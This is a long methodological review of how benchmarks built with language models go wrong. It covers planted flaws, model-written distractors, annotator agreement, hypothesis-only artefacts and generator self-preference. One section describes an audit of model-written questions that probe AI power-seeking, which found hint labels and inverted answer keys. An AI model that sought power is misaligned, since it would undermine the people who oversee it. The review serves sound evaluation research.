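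The benchmark's second weakness is that none of the three stages Pushkar and colleagues describe (collecting files, choosing suitable flaws and inserting them) confirms that the flaws are really there. Running the code might have exposed missing ones. Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files with one insertion but only 46% in files with nine. The researchers attribute this kind of drop to models stopping after they find a few flaws. But the generator may also have failed to insert all nine flaws into a long file. If it inserted only six, a perfect reviewer would score 67%.

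In one confirmed case, RTLReviewBench counts a correct report as a false alarm. All twelve models rejected one of the supposedly correct modules. For one combination of inputs, the specification's grid of required outputs has a 1, but the module produces a 0. The module still passes its tests. Mahmud acknowledges the mismatch but leaves the module in the main set, where it accounts for 12 of the 325 recorded false rejections.

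In BuggyMLE, a model can fail a task even when its code scores higher than the clean version, the code before bugs were planted. Wu and colleagues built the clean versions themselves, one for each of 22 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Half of them score no better than the median human entry, which leaves plenty of room for improvements other than fixing the planted bugs. At the level with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 brought the test score back to at least 99% of the clean version's in 14 projects, but it fixed every planted bug in only three. Its code beat the clean version in ten projects, so in at least seven of those it failed only because it had not fixed every planted bug.

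Wu's team argues that the recovered score overstates how much the model repaired, which is right if the benchmark is meant to measure debugging. The remaining bugs could cause trouble later. But someone who mainly wants accurate predictions would count those seven projects as successes.

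## Wrong options written by a model in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, a distractor is a single wrong option, often no longer than a sentence, so its faults are much easier to see than those of a distractor in an office file. The latter may run to a thousand words, and someone has to read all of them to find out whether it is harmless.

A good wrong option must be wrong but still tempt people who don't know the answer. These demands conflict because the easiest way to make an option tempting is to make it resemble the right answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the popular exam-question set MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. The question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The recorded answer is "zero", and one of the added options, "does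 not change", means the same thing. Models that can solve the problem split between the two, so the question looks difficult. A benchmark builder who judged wrong options only by how many models chose them would keep this one.

Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on the harder MMLU-Pro. But BenchMarker, a toolkit that uses language models as judges, found a second correct answer in 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 10% in MMLU, and implausible options in 17%, up from 7%.

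This doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes worse options than people do. An MMLU question has three wrong options, and an MMLU-Pro question has up to nine. If each wrong option is independently faulty with probability f, the share of questions with at least one faulty option among n is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If each option meant to be wrong has the same independent chance f of being correct, a second correct answer in 10% of questions with three such options corresponds to an f of 3.5%. A second correct answer in 22% of questions with nine such options corresponds to an f of 2.7%. The larger number of options may therefore explain the whole increase from 10% to 22%, though the comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different questions.

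### Options that the source contradicts

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, apply a strict rule for deciding that an option is wrong. Their dataset, ArcticQA, has 194 questions, each based on one research paper about the Arctic. Language models carry out every step:

1. A model reads the paper and picks out the main finding and the evidence for it.
2. Another model writes a question about the finding that makes sense without the paper and states the relevant conditions, such as the place and season.
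3. A model that has not seen the answer works it out from the question and the evidence, and lists any alternatives. A verifier compares the result with the recorded answer.
4. A writer model proposes four to six wrong options by changing a number, a category, the direction of a change, the scope or an entity.
5. A separate check keeps an option only if specific evidence in the paper contradicts it under the conditions in the question. It rejects any option that a reasonable reading of the paper could support.

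Suppose a paper reports that seabirds at one colony began laying nine days earlier in warm springs, and the question asks how warm springs affected breeding there. "Laying began nine days later" works as a wrong option because the paper contradicts it. If nobody counted the eggs, the paper doesn't rule out "the birds laid fewer eggs", which may well be true. A generator that treated everything missing from the paper as false would wrongly keep that option.

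The rule checks only that an option is wrong. Whether it is tempting depends on the small changes in step 4, which seem to work. The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Terra, which almost never declined to answer, chose the recorded answer about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. However, some of its errors may have been defensible answers. No Arctic expert reviewed any of the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error rate is unmeasured. If the models that check the options misread a paper in the same way as the model that wrote them, they will miss the mistake.

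A second version of each question, with the right answer replaced by a fourth wrong option, could help find supposedly wrong options that are true. Both versions let the model abstain. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time when the right answer was present and 2.1% when it was missing, so it nearly always chose a wrong option in the second version. If many models choose the same replacement, that option is either very tempting or true, and an expert should review it before the others.

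### Options that most models reject

A builder can also have models vote on which wrong options to keep. In *Proof2Hybrid*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an algebraic geometry benchmark this way. They took definitions and proofs from an open online textbook and had five models alter a condition, keyword or formula in each. Four models then each judged every altered statement three times. Peng and colleagues kept a statement if seven to ten of the 12 votes were that it was wrong. They dropped statements with more such votes because the mistake was too obvious, and those with fewer because the statement might be true or impossible to settle.

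An invented version with 20 votes and limits of 12 and 18 shows what such a filter keeps:

| Altered statement | Votes calling it wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False, with an obvious contradiction | 20 | Dropped as too easy |
| False, with a subtle mistake | 15 | Kept |
| False, but most models miss the mistake | 8 | Dropped |
| True, and most models accept it | 3 | Dropped |
| True, but most models think it is false | 14 | Kept, and recorded as false |

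The last statement survives because the filter uses only the votes. If each vote on a true statement were independently mistaken 60% of the time, the statement would have a 60% chance of landing between the limits. A false statement that the models recognise as false 95% of the time would have only a 26% chance, because it would usually get 19 or 20 votes. The upper limit makes the options harder by removing the most clearly false ones.

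Peng and colleagues argue that models tend to accept a statement when they find no mistake in it, so true statements should get few votes against them. This is probably right in most cases, but in their own example, OpenAI's o3, one of the four voting models, rejected a correct proof for supposedly missing a step. If three of the four models made the same mistake every time, a true statement would get nine votes against it and stay in as a wrong option.

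Faulty altered statements seem to have been rare. Mathematicians audited every question and found that more than 98.75% of the altered statements were both false and plausible, which leaves at most about 23 faulty ones out of 1,824. A likely reason is that changing a condition in a carefully written textbook usually makes the result false. Altering a sentence in an office email is much less likely to make it false.

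Even in mathematics, whether a statement is false can be debatable. One altered definition in the same example requires a number r to be less than d, where the textbook allows them to be equal. o3 accepted the definition because it contains no contradiction, and lost half the credit. The altered version excludes standard cases, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had good reason to reject it, but an unusual definition isn't false in the way an invalid proof is. The format reduces this problem because each question has six statements on different topics and the model is told that exactly two are correct, so it can choose the two best.

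### What a kappa of 0.39 means

In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency describe PubHealthBench, their set of 8,090 questions about British public health guidance. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two questions for each passage, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. To get suitable wrong answers, the researchers relied mainly on instructions in the prompt. They told the model to make these answers "incorrect but very plausible and challenging even for a public health expert" and not to include correct ones. Another model then removed about 8% of the questions as possibly faulty.

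To test this automatic filter, two experts reviewed 150 questions from an early version of the generator that made more mistakes. They labelled each question valid or gave it one of four faults, such as ambiguous wording or several correct answers. The experts agreed on 81% of the questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

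where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if both reviewers handed out their labels at random, each keeping their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. With p at 0.81 and κ at 0.39, c must be about 0.69. Chance agreement is high because most questions are valid, so two reviewers who each accepted 81% of the questions at random would agree on 69% of them.

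In a simplified example with only two labels, suppose each expert rejected 28 of the 150 questions and they agreed on 81% of the 150. Both then rejected the same 14, and there were another 28 that one expert rejected and the other accepted. Kappa is 0.39. The experts would agree on most of the good questions but on only a third of those that either of them found faulty.

The agreement on faulty questions matters most for a claim that each question has only one correct answer. Harris and colleagues report that even experts struggled to decide how much ambiguity to allow and how different a wrong option had to be from the right one. One expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that a question has a single correct answer.

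The finished benchmark used a better generator, so the kappa does not apply to it. Experts reviewed 800 of its questions and judged about 5.5% invalid or ambiguous, mostly because an option marked wrong was as good as the recorded answer. Pairs of experts reviewed the first 150 and settled disagreements as a group, but only one expert reviewed each of the other 650. The published range of 4.1 to 7.3% accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that another expert would have judged a question differently.

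These faults have little effect on the scores. Models still chose the recorded answer to about 60% of the invalid questions, and Harris and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would score about 97%. But the wrong options may be too easy to eliminate. When models answered the reviewed questions without any options, o1's score fell from 91% to 74% and Phi-4-14B's from 86% to 39%. Part of the drop occurred because the judge also rejected answers that omitted or contradicted parts of the guidance.

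| Benchmark | Why the builders consider an option wrong | What makes it tempting | Faults found by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcticQA | Evidence in the paper contradicts it | Small changes to the finding | No expert review |
| Proof2Hybrid | 7 to 10 of 12 model votes reject it | At least two votes accept it | Under 1.25% of wrong options |
| PubHealthBench | The prompt forbids correct options, and a model looks for faults | The prompt asks for plausible options | About 5.5% of questions |

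The last two error rates are closer than they look. With six wrong options per question, 5.5% of questions corresponds to about 0.9% of options, so a low error rate per option can still affect many questions. The subjects and standards differ, so this comparison does not show that a prompt works as well as a vote.

### Can a model answer from the options alone?

A wrong option can also reveal the right answer by being too different from it. Balepur and colleagues test for this by showing three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the options and having them choose one and guess the question.

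One question asks which of four items belongs in a recycling bin: used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates or leftover medicine. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only one connected with a drink, which is irrelevant to recycling. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle and infer the real question. Balepur and colleagues count only the first case as a shortcut. They flag a question if the models choose the right option by majority vote but the guessed question does not match the real one.

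This distinction greatly changes the results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The models chose the right option without the question 83% of the time, but BenchMarker flagged only 6% of the questions. The 6% figure may be too low. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model might recall a question from its options and appear to have inferred it.

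Whether inferring the question is harmless also depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that reconstructs the recycling question still has to know what is recyclable, so the item remains a fair test of knowledge. But the item would be a poor test of reading if the answer were supposed to come from a document the model never saw. The same applies to inferring PROBE's hidden problem from its list of actions.

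To validate GPT-5 as the judge, a researcher compared 271 guessed questions with the real ones. A second researcher checked 50 of them and agreed with the first 84% of the time. GPT-5's answers matched the human labels 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61, while always answering "no shortcut" would have matched them 64% of the time. GPT-5 is useful for finding suspicious questions, but it makes too many mistakes to decide alone which ones to delete. The sample deliberately included many questions that GPT-5 had flagged, so GPT-5's accuracy may differ on a benchmark where shortcuts are rare.

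### Shortcuts, writing flaws and rankings

Balepur and colleagues found that ten models did no better on questions with a flagged shortcut than on those without, averaging 77% on both across 12 benchmarks. Models given the question may not need the shortcut, or the flagged questions may be harder in other ways. Removing the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking.

Writing flaws were more clearly related to scores. The toolkit checks each question against 19 rules from education research, which cover unclear wording, implausible options and multiple correct answers, but also minor matters such as numbers out of order. Models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.927 with the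 original, compared with 0.986 when questions were removed at random.

The top three models had been within 1.3 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. Flawed questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to their wording. The result is a good reason to check close rankings, but it doesn't show which of the 19 rules matter.

Models do not reliably repair flawed questions. Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite the TruthfulQA questions, given a list of the questions' flaws. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

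### From options to documents

The same conflict affects distractor documents, since the urgent details that PROBE adds to make them tempting can also create a real problem. The checks used for wrong options are harder to apply to documents. An option answers one stated question, so a checker can compare it with the source and reject it. But a document makes many statements, and the model under test must find whatever is wrong. A document that is irrelevant to the planted problem can still reveal another, so each one needs a blind search for other problems as well as a comparison with the answer key.

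Wilcox and colleagues' rule suggests a way to write better distractor documents. A problem can be real even if the answer key omits it, just as an option can be true even if the paper doesn't mention it. A builder could therefore require the file to contain evidence that settles each apparent problem in a distractor. In the museum example, the minutes could still mention the expired fire-alarm certificate if a later email confirmed that an inspector had renewed it. A careless model might report the certificate as a problem, but a careful one could use the email to show why it is not the answer. The answered requests in AutoBuddy-Bench, which caused most of its false positives, are distractors of this kind.

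## Giveaway patterns in test questions written by models

Someone who reads one test item carefully can notice a wrong answer key or an implausible option, but not a pattern that runs through thousands of items. If a third of the true statements in a dataset begin with the same word, each one still looks normal on its own. To find such patterns, researchers train a program on the whole dataset and check whether it can predict the recorded answers from information that should not be enough to determine them.

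### One sentence without the other

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item pairs a premise, such as "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", with a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise ("There are two women outdoors"), contradiction if it contradicts the premise ("There are two women in the living room") and neutral if it does neither. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers had crowdworkers read photo captions and write, for each one, a sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

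In 2018, several research groups found that a program could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) cites an accuracy of 67.0% from one of these studies, about twice the accuracy of guessing.

The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often used the same words for the same label. An easy way to contradict a photo caption, for example, is to write that the person is asleep, because people in photographs are usually doing something. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, examined a third of SNLI and found that 84% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were 93% of those containing "Nobody". Neutral hypotheses often added a detail that the caption did not mention, so 85% of all hypotheses containing "tall" were neutral.

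In a partial-input test of this kind, the researcher chooses one part of the items to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a new model on the reduced training items, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test items. Training lets the model learn which words go with which label, which a person could not tell from a few items. Choices-only tests of multiple-choice questions also withhold part of each item, but they use existing models without further training.

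### The crowdworkers' instructions, given to models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost exactly the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Each model wrote 133,629 training hypotheses for the same captions. Proebsting and Poliak then trained one hypothesis-only program on each model's sentences and another on the crowdworkers'. They tested every program on all four datasets:

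| Program trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowdworkers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

When the training and test sentences came from the same model, the program predicted 86 to 96% of the labels without seeing a premise. GPT-4's labels were the easiest to predict this way, although they were also the most reliable. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of the crowdworkers'. Anyone choosing between the datasets by checking labels would therefore have picked the one with the strongest artefacts.

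The cues were also very simple. In Mistral's dataset, 99% of the hypotheses containing the capitalised word "There" were entailments, and the word appeared in more than a third of all entailments. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, or over a fifth of them. The phrase validly contradicts a caption about hiking, so a reviewer would have no reason to object until it had come up several times. A program that used only the ten most informative words got more than 60% of the labels right on each model's dataset. On the crowdworkers' sentences, a ten-word program did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

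Some of the giveaway words came from the instructions, including "There" and Mistral's "sitting" and "couch". Language models often copy features of the examples in a prompt. The crowdworkers read nearly the same instructions, but "There" is not a giveaway in their sentences. A builder could vary the examples between calls to the generator so that no single wording affects the whole dataset.

The program trained on crowdworkers' sentences was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new ones by crowdworkers (72%), so GPT-4 seems to have used the crowdworkers' patterns more consistently than they did. It may have learned these patterns from SNLI during training, but it did not simply copy the dataset, since its sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same captions. Programs trained on one model's sentences also reached 68 to 81% accuracy on another's, so using a second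 generator would probably not remove the cues.

These accuracies measure how much the hypotheses reveal, and a tested model may not use all of it. The programs learned from over 100,000 labelled examples, whereas a model that takes a new benchmark usually has none. But the cues work across datasets, so a model could have learned them elsewhere. The generators date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately did not filter the output, so a careful builder with a newer model might produce questions with far fewer giveaways.

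A generator of planted defects could similarly overuse one kind of defect. If 200 of 1,000 invented office workers were waiting for a late approval from the legal department, a model could score well by looking for late approvals. No single file would look suspicious, and PROBE's search for artefacts used only five items at a time, so it would probably miss the repetition.

### A cue that neither half contains

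A benchmark builder can stop a hypothesis from revealing its label by pairing it with several different premises, but the premise can still give the label away. Feng and colleagues showed this with an extreme case. They made three copies of every SNLI item, one for each label, and replaced each premise with the name of the label. Each hypothesis appears equally often with every label, so a program that sees only the hypotheses can do no better than chance, even though a program that also sees the premises can read the answer there.

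Testing the premises alone would expose this. Feng and colleagues therefore made another version, which puts a code word in each sentence and bases the label on the pair, so the code words give the answer only when both sentences are read together.

The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a benchmark contains small files from Dana's museum, each with a supplier's email and a calendar entry. The task is to decide whether the dates in them conflict. Four of the files look like this:

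| Email begins | Calendar entry reads | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear Dana" | "Meeting of the Board" | Conflict |
| "Hi Dana" | "board mtg" | Conflict |
| "Dear Dana" | "board mtg" | No conflict |
| "Hi Dana" | "Meeting of the Board" | No conflict |

Each greeting appears once with a conflict and once without, as does each style of calendar entry. A program that uses the style of only one document is right half the time, so the dataset passes both partial-input tests. But the dates conflict exactly when the two documents are equally formal, so a model that learned this rule could answer all four items without comparing dates. This pattern might arise if the generator wrote both documents in one step when planting a conflict and in separate steps otherwise.

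The builder could catch this by blanking out the dates in both documents and training a program to predict which files contain a conflict. If the program succeeded, it would have to be using something other than the dates. It would need to be able to learn combinations of cues, since neither style alone indicates a conflict.

Feng and colleagues also looked for combined cues in the real SNLI data. Their hypothesis-only program reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first program's errors (4.5 / 29.9). In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added word is "camera". The program correctly changed its answer to contradiction, probably because people in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

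Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That label fits "camera" but is less fair for their other example, in which "train" helps the program infer that a boy is playing with toys. A toy train is a toy, so the word is part of the intended evidence, and the 15% probably includes some legitimate reasoning from very little information.

Builders can also use partial-input programs to reject items during construction, but this has a similar limit. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of such programs and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model given the whole item, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering may produce items only just hard enough to fool the filter.

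A high score on a partial-input test shows that that part of the input contains a usable cue. A low score is much less informative, because it shows only that one program failed to find a cue there.

### CondaQA and DROP, rewritten by a model

Generated questions can also be easier than human-written ones even when no single word gives away the answer. Gill and colleagues compared human-written and generated versions of CondaQA and DROP, two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement, such as that adult manatees lack canine teeth. DROP questions require counting, comparing or calculating with details in the passage.

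Gill and colleagues called a generated question valid if it followed the original dataset's guidelines. A CondaQA question had to be about an implication of the negated statement. A DROP question had to require discrete reasoning, such as counting or arithmetic, and its answer could not be stated directly in the passage. This standard is narrower than score validity because it does not cover whether a model could answer without the passage.

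Meeting even this standard took several rounds of work. Given the crowdworkers' instructions for CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo wrote only four valid questions out of 16. The researchers then wrote new prompts, had the model generate eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed all the automatic filters. In the final samples, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. In an earlier check of the final DROP prompt, all 16 questions had been valid, which again shows that a small sample without errors is weak evidence of validity.

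Sixteen other language researchers then compared generated and human-written material. They accepted 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones. The researcher who had checked the prompts accepted 77.4% of the same generated questions, so even specialists applied the guidelines differently. The comparison cost $256, and collecting answers cost another $1,744. Neither figure includes the time the researcher spent checking 421 questions and 926 edits during development.

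Five models then took both versions. The CondaQA columns show accuracy, and the DROP columns show F1 for word overlap with the key.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
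| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All the models scored higher on the generated questions. The samples are small, with at most 66 generated questions per test, but the gap on DROP ranges from 17 to 24 points across the models.

Gill and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the full human-written DROP test, where it scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The human questions in the comparison therefore seem unusually hard for DROP. They came from a set that experts had chosen to turn into more complicated versions, and those experts may have preferred harder questions. Gill and colleagues checked whether a high share of numerical answers explained the low scores, but the generated questions had an even higher share. The comparison shows only that the generated questions were easier than these human ones, not that they were easier than DROP as a whole.

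Gill and colleagues also conclude that the generated CondaQA questions rank models differently from the human-written ones, but the evidence is weak. Each CondaQA question comes with four versions of its passage, some of which change or remove the negation, and a strict score counts only questions that a model answers correctly for all four. On this score, Llama came first on the human-written questions (51.2%) and last on the generated ones (36.4%). However, there were only 44 generated questions, and when the researchers put each passage in a separate chat, Llama scored about the same on the human-written questions (27.9%) and the generated ones (27.3%). On the DROP questions, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions.

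### Does easier mean less valid?

An easy question can be sound. One generated CondaQA question is whether a canine tooth could belong to an adult manatee. To answer it, a reader needs the passage or some knowledge of manatees, and has to draw a short inference from a negated statement, the skill CondaQA is meant to test.

Some of the other published examples are easy for worse reasons. One passage describes Sigma Octantis, a star near the south celestial pole that is barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question asks whether inexperienced sailors could easily navigate by it on a cloudless night. The generated question asks whether the star would be reliable "under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas". No star is reliable under cloudy skies, so a model can answer without the passage, and the item fails the necessity requirement.

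One DROP passage describes an American football game. The human-written question asks how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, so the reader has to find both and subtract. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. The passage almost states the answer by calling his last one "his second of the game".

If many of the generated questions resemble these two, the higher scores partly reflect shortcuts. If most resemble the manatee question, the scores are valid but measure a narrower ability, because a model that handles one short inference may still fail at longer ones. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. This is consistent with the generated questions being simpler, but it does not rule out shortcuts. Testing models on both versions without the passages would help separate the two explanations.

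Ambiguity in the human-written questions could also widen the gap, because Gill and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions only from the generated versions. But people scored 91.9% on CondaQA and 96.4 on DROP in the original studies, so ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the gap.

### Questions about a model's own inclinations

In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions meant to reveal dangerous inclinations in AI models, such as a desire for power. Language models wrote roughly two thirds of the questions and people wrote the rest. Because the questions have no right answers, the answer key marks the option that would show the inclination, and a model's score is how often it picks that option.

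Researchers who audited the set in 2024 found faults that a quick look at the affected items would have caught. Some options contained hints, such as "(CORRECT)", "DON'T PICK THIS" or a note that the answer shows power-seeking. If a model follows such a label, its answer is not evidence of its inclinations. Other items had no question or lacked answer options, and some appeared more than ten times. In the power and wealth categories, the auditors found entire answer keys inverted.

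The auditors also compared two models' answers to the human-written and model-written questions in each of the 16 categories. The rates differed between the two sets by an average of 14 points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest difference was in Haiku's answers on power-seeking, where it chose the power-seeking option in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. An inverted answer key for the model-written questions could explain most of this difference, since the correct figure would then be 12%, much closer to the human-written result.

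Differences in subject matter also contributed to the gap. The auditors generated new questions with a newer model and reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points, but only after telling the model which topics the human-written questions covered. A different response rate therefore doesn't show which set is better. A model might accept power over a household budget but refuse it over a country, so its response rate will depend on which kind of question the set mostly contains.

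A language-model judge rated the model-written questions higher on average than the human-written ones (8.1 versus 7.2 out of 10). Yet a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart with 99% accuracy from numerical summaries of the questions' meaning. As with GPT-4's inference data, good ratings for individual items did not show whether the dataset as a whole had a peculiar pattern.

### Generated questions in Polish classrooms

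Human test-takers can provide evidence that neither a classifier nor a judge can. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues tested 1,201 Polish fourth-graders in autumn 2024, using 96 items from TIMSS, the IEA's international mathematics and science test, and 96 items generated by GPT-4o. Each pupil answered about a quarter of the items, so each item received about 300 responses.

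The researchers corrected small errors and removed duplicates and obviously faulty items, but otherwise did little editing. They chose a third of the generated items from those that experts had rated favourably. They then estimated each item's properties with a standard statistical model, in which

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, with 0 as the average, and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the item separates strong pupils from weak ones. When a is 1, an average pupil has a 12% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 2. If a is negative, stronger pupils are less likely to give the recorded answer, often because the answer key is wrong or the question is misleading. The method that found flawed GSM8K questions looks for this pattern in language models' answers.

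| Problem | TIMSS items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger pupils did worse (a at or below 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Weak separation (a between 0 and 0.5) | 6 | 11 |
| Too easy (b below −2) | 4 | 14 |
| Too difficult (b above 2) | 1 | 18 |
| A wrong option that hardly anyone chose | 23 | 16 |
| At least one problem of any kind | 37 | 55 |

The last row also includes items with other statistical problems. The generated items seem to do better on the count of unpopular wrong options, but the researchers did not apply that check to multiple-choice items that at least 85% of pupils solved. The generated test had more very easy items, so more of its items were probably exempt.

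The main weakness of the generated items was their level of difficulty. The mathematics items were often too easy, especially the multiple-choice ones, while the science items that required a written answer were often too hard. The researchers had to exclude one science item from the analysis because every pupil who attempted it got it wrong. Asking GPT-4o for challenging items did not reliably make them harder. So generated questions are not always easier than human ones, at least for children.

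Expert selection helped only in science. Of the 16 science items chosen for their good ratings, one was too difficult, compared with 12 of the 32 others. In mathematics, the experts' choices were worse than the rest, with problems in 10 of 16 items.

GPT-4o also repeated itself, much as its predecessor had when writing inference data. About 10% of the items it generated were close duplicates, and some repetition remained after the researchers' checks. Two mathematics items both asked for the area of an 8 by 5 centimetre rectangle. A pupil who solves one will almost certainly solve the other, so the second item adds little information.

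Some generated questions had no answer. One asked for the largest number that could be added to 84 so that the sum was still divisible by 4. There is no largest number, because any multiple of 4 works. When the researchers asked the model to solve the question, it answered 4, even though its explanation listed 8, 12 and 16 as numbers that would also work. A benchmark builder who relied on the generator to check its own questions might have kept this one.

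Despite these faults, the generated items measured nearly the same abilities as the original TIMSS items. The estimated correlation between the abilities measured by the two sets was 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science, where 1 would mean that both sets ranked the pupils identically apart from measurement error. These correlations are much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion that the questions look suitable.

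This evidence is still about children. The experts noticed that the correct option often stood out from the others, which a pupil could exploit. But a pupil who sees about 48 items and gets no feedback has little chance to learn a pattern such as the use of "There". A language model may already have learned such patterns from thousands of similar questions. A benchmark for models therefore needs a trained classifier to look for giveaways, even if its questions work well in a classroom.

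## Tests that favour the model that wrote them

A benchmark could inflate the scores of its generator or other models from the same company, because these models may already have learned the patterns in the generated text. Pasternak and colleagues mixed three generators in PROBE to reduce this risk.

### GPT-5 on files from three generators

Pasternak and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each generate 53 items, then tested GPT-5 on all the items. PROBE uses retrieval F1 to score how well a model finds the evidence documents.

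| Generator | GPT-5's retrieval F1 | GPT-5's end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

Pasternak and colleagues infer that each model family leaves its own artefacts in the files, and that GPT-5 can exploit those left by OpenAI's models. The retrieval gap, 0.882 against 0.564, is too large to be chance. Even if the scores varied as much as possible from item to item, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 0.16.

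But GPT-5 was the only model tested, so we can't tell whether it scored lower on Claude's files because they were less familiar or because they are harder for every model. Claude might, for example, have written distractors that look more like the evidence, or made the evidence less explicit.

The end-to-end results fit the family explanation poorly. The scores of 30.2% and 26.4% correspond to 16 and 14 items out of 53, and a two-item difference is well within sampling error (about 17 points either way). The gap between the two OpenAI generators is much larger, at 21.7 points, and a shared family can't explain it. GPT-5 found nearly all the evidence in GPT-5-mini's files but resolved fewer than a third of the problems, so whatever made the evidence easy to find did not make the problems easy to solve.

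It is also unclear how much each of the three generators contributed to the final benchmark. The main text calls GPT-4.1 the "primary model", while an appendix describes combining several models within each item. Both could be true, but neither gives each model's share. GPT-5's search score was 0.65 on the full benchmark, compared with an average of 0.80 on the three single-generator sets, so files that mix generators may be harder.

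Using more than one model to write the documents in a file can also create an artefact. If one model wrote the evidence and another wrote most of the distractors, the evidence would stand out by its style. A builder can avoid this by choosing at random which model writes each document.

### Separating familiarity from difficulty

To separate the two explanations, a builder can have both generators take both tests. Suppose models A and B get these invented scores:

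| Tested model | A's items | B's items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Both models do better on A's items, so those are probably easier. But model A does better by 0.20 and model B by only 0.10. Let d be the difference in difficulty and g the advantage a model has on its own items, assumed equal for both models. Model A benefits from both on its own items, while model B loses its advantage there:

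d + g = 0.20

d − g = 0.10

The difference in difficulty is therefore 0.15 and the own-item advantage is 0.05. Someone who tested only model A might have attributed the whole gap of 0.20 to familiarity, which is four times the actual advantage.

The estimated difference in difficulty depends on the assumption of equal advantages, because the four scores determine only the sum of the two advantages, 0.10. If model A had an advantage of 0.10 and model B had none, the difference in difficulty would be 0.10. Testing a third model, unrelated to either generator, would help to settle this, because the gap between its scores on the two sets directly estimates the difference in difficulty.

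PROBE's experiment supplies only the GPT-5 row of such a table. GPT-5's retrieval F1 was 0.318 higher on GPT-4.1's files than on Claude's. If a Claude model showed the same gap, the cause would be the difficulty of Claude's files, whereas an equal gap in the opposite direction would point to each model's familiarity with files from its own family. Running a Claude model and an unrelated one on the 159 existing files would be enough to find out.

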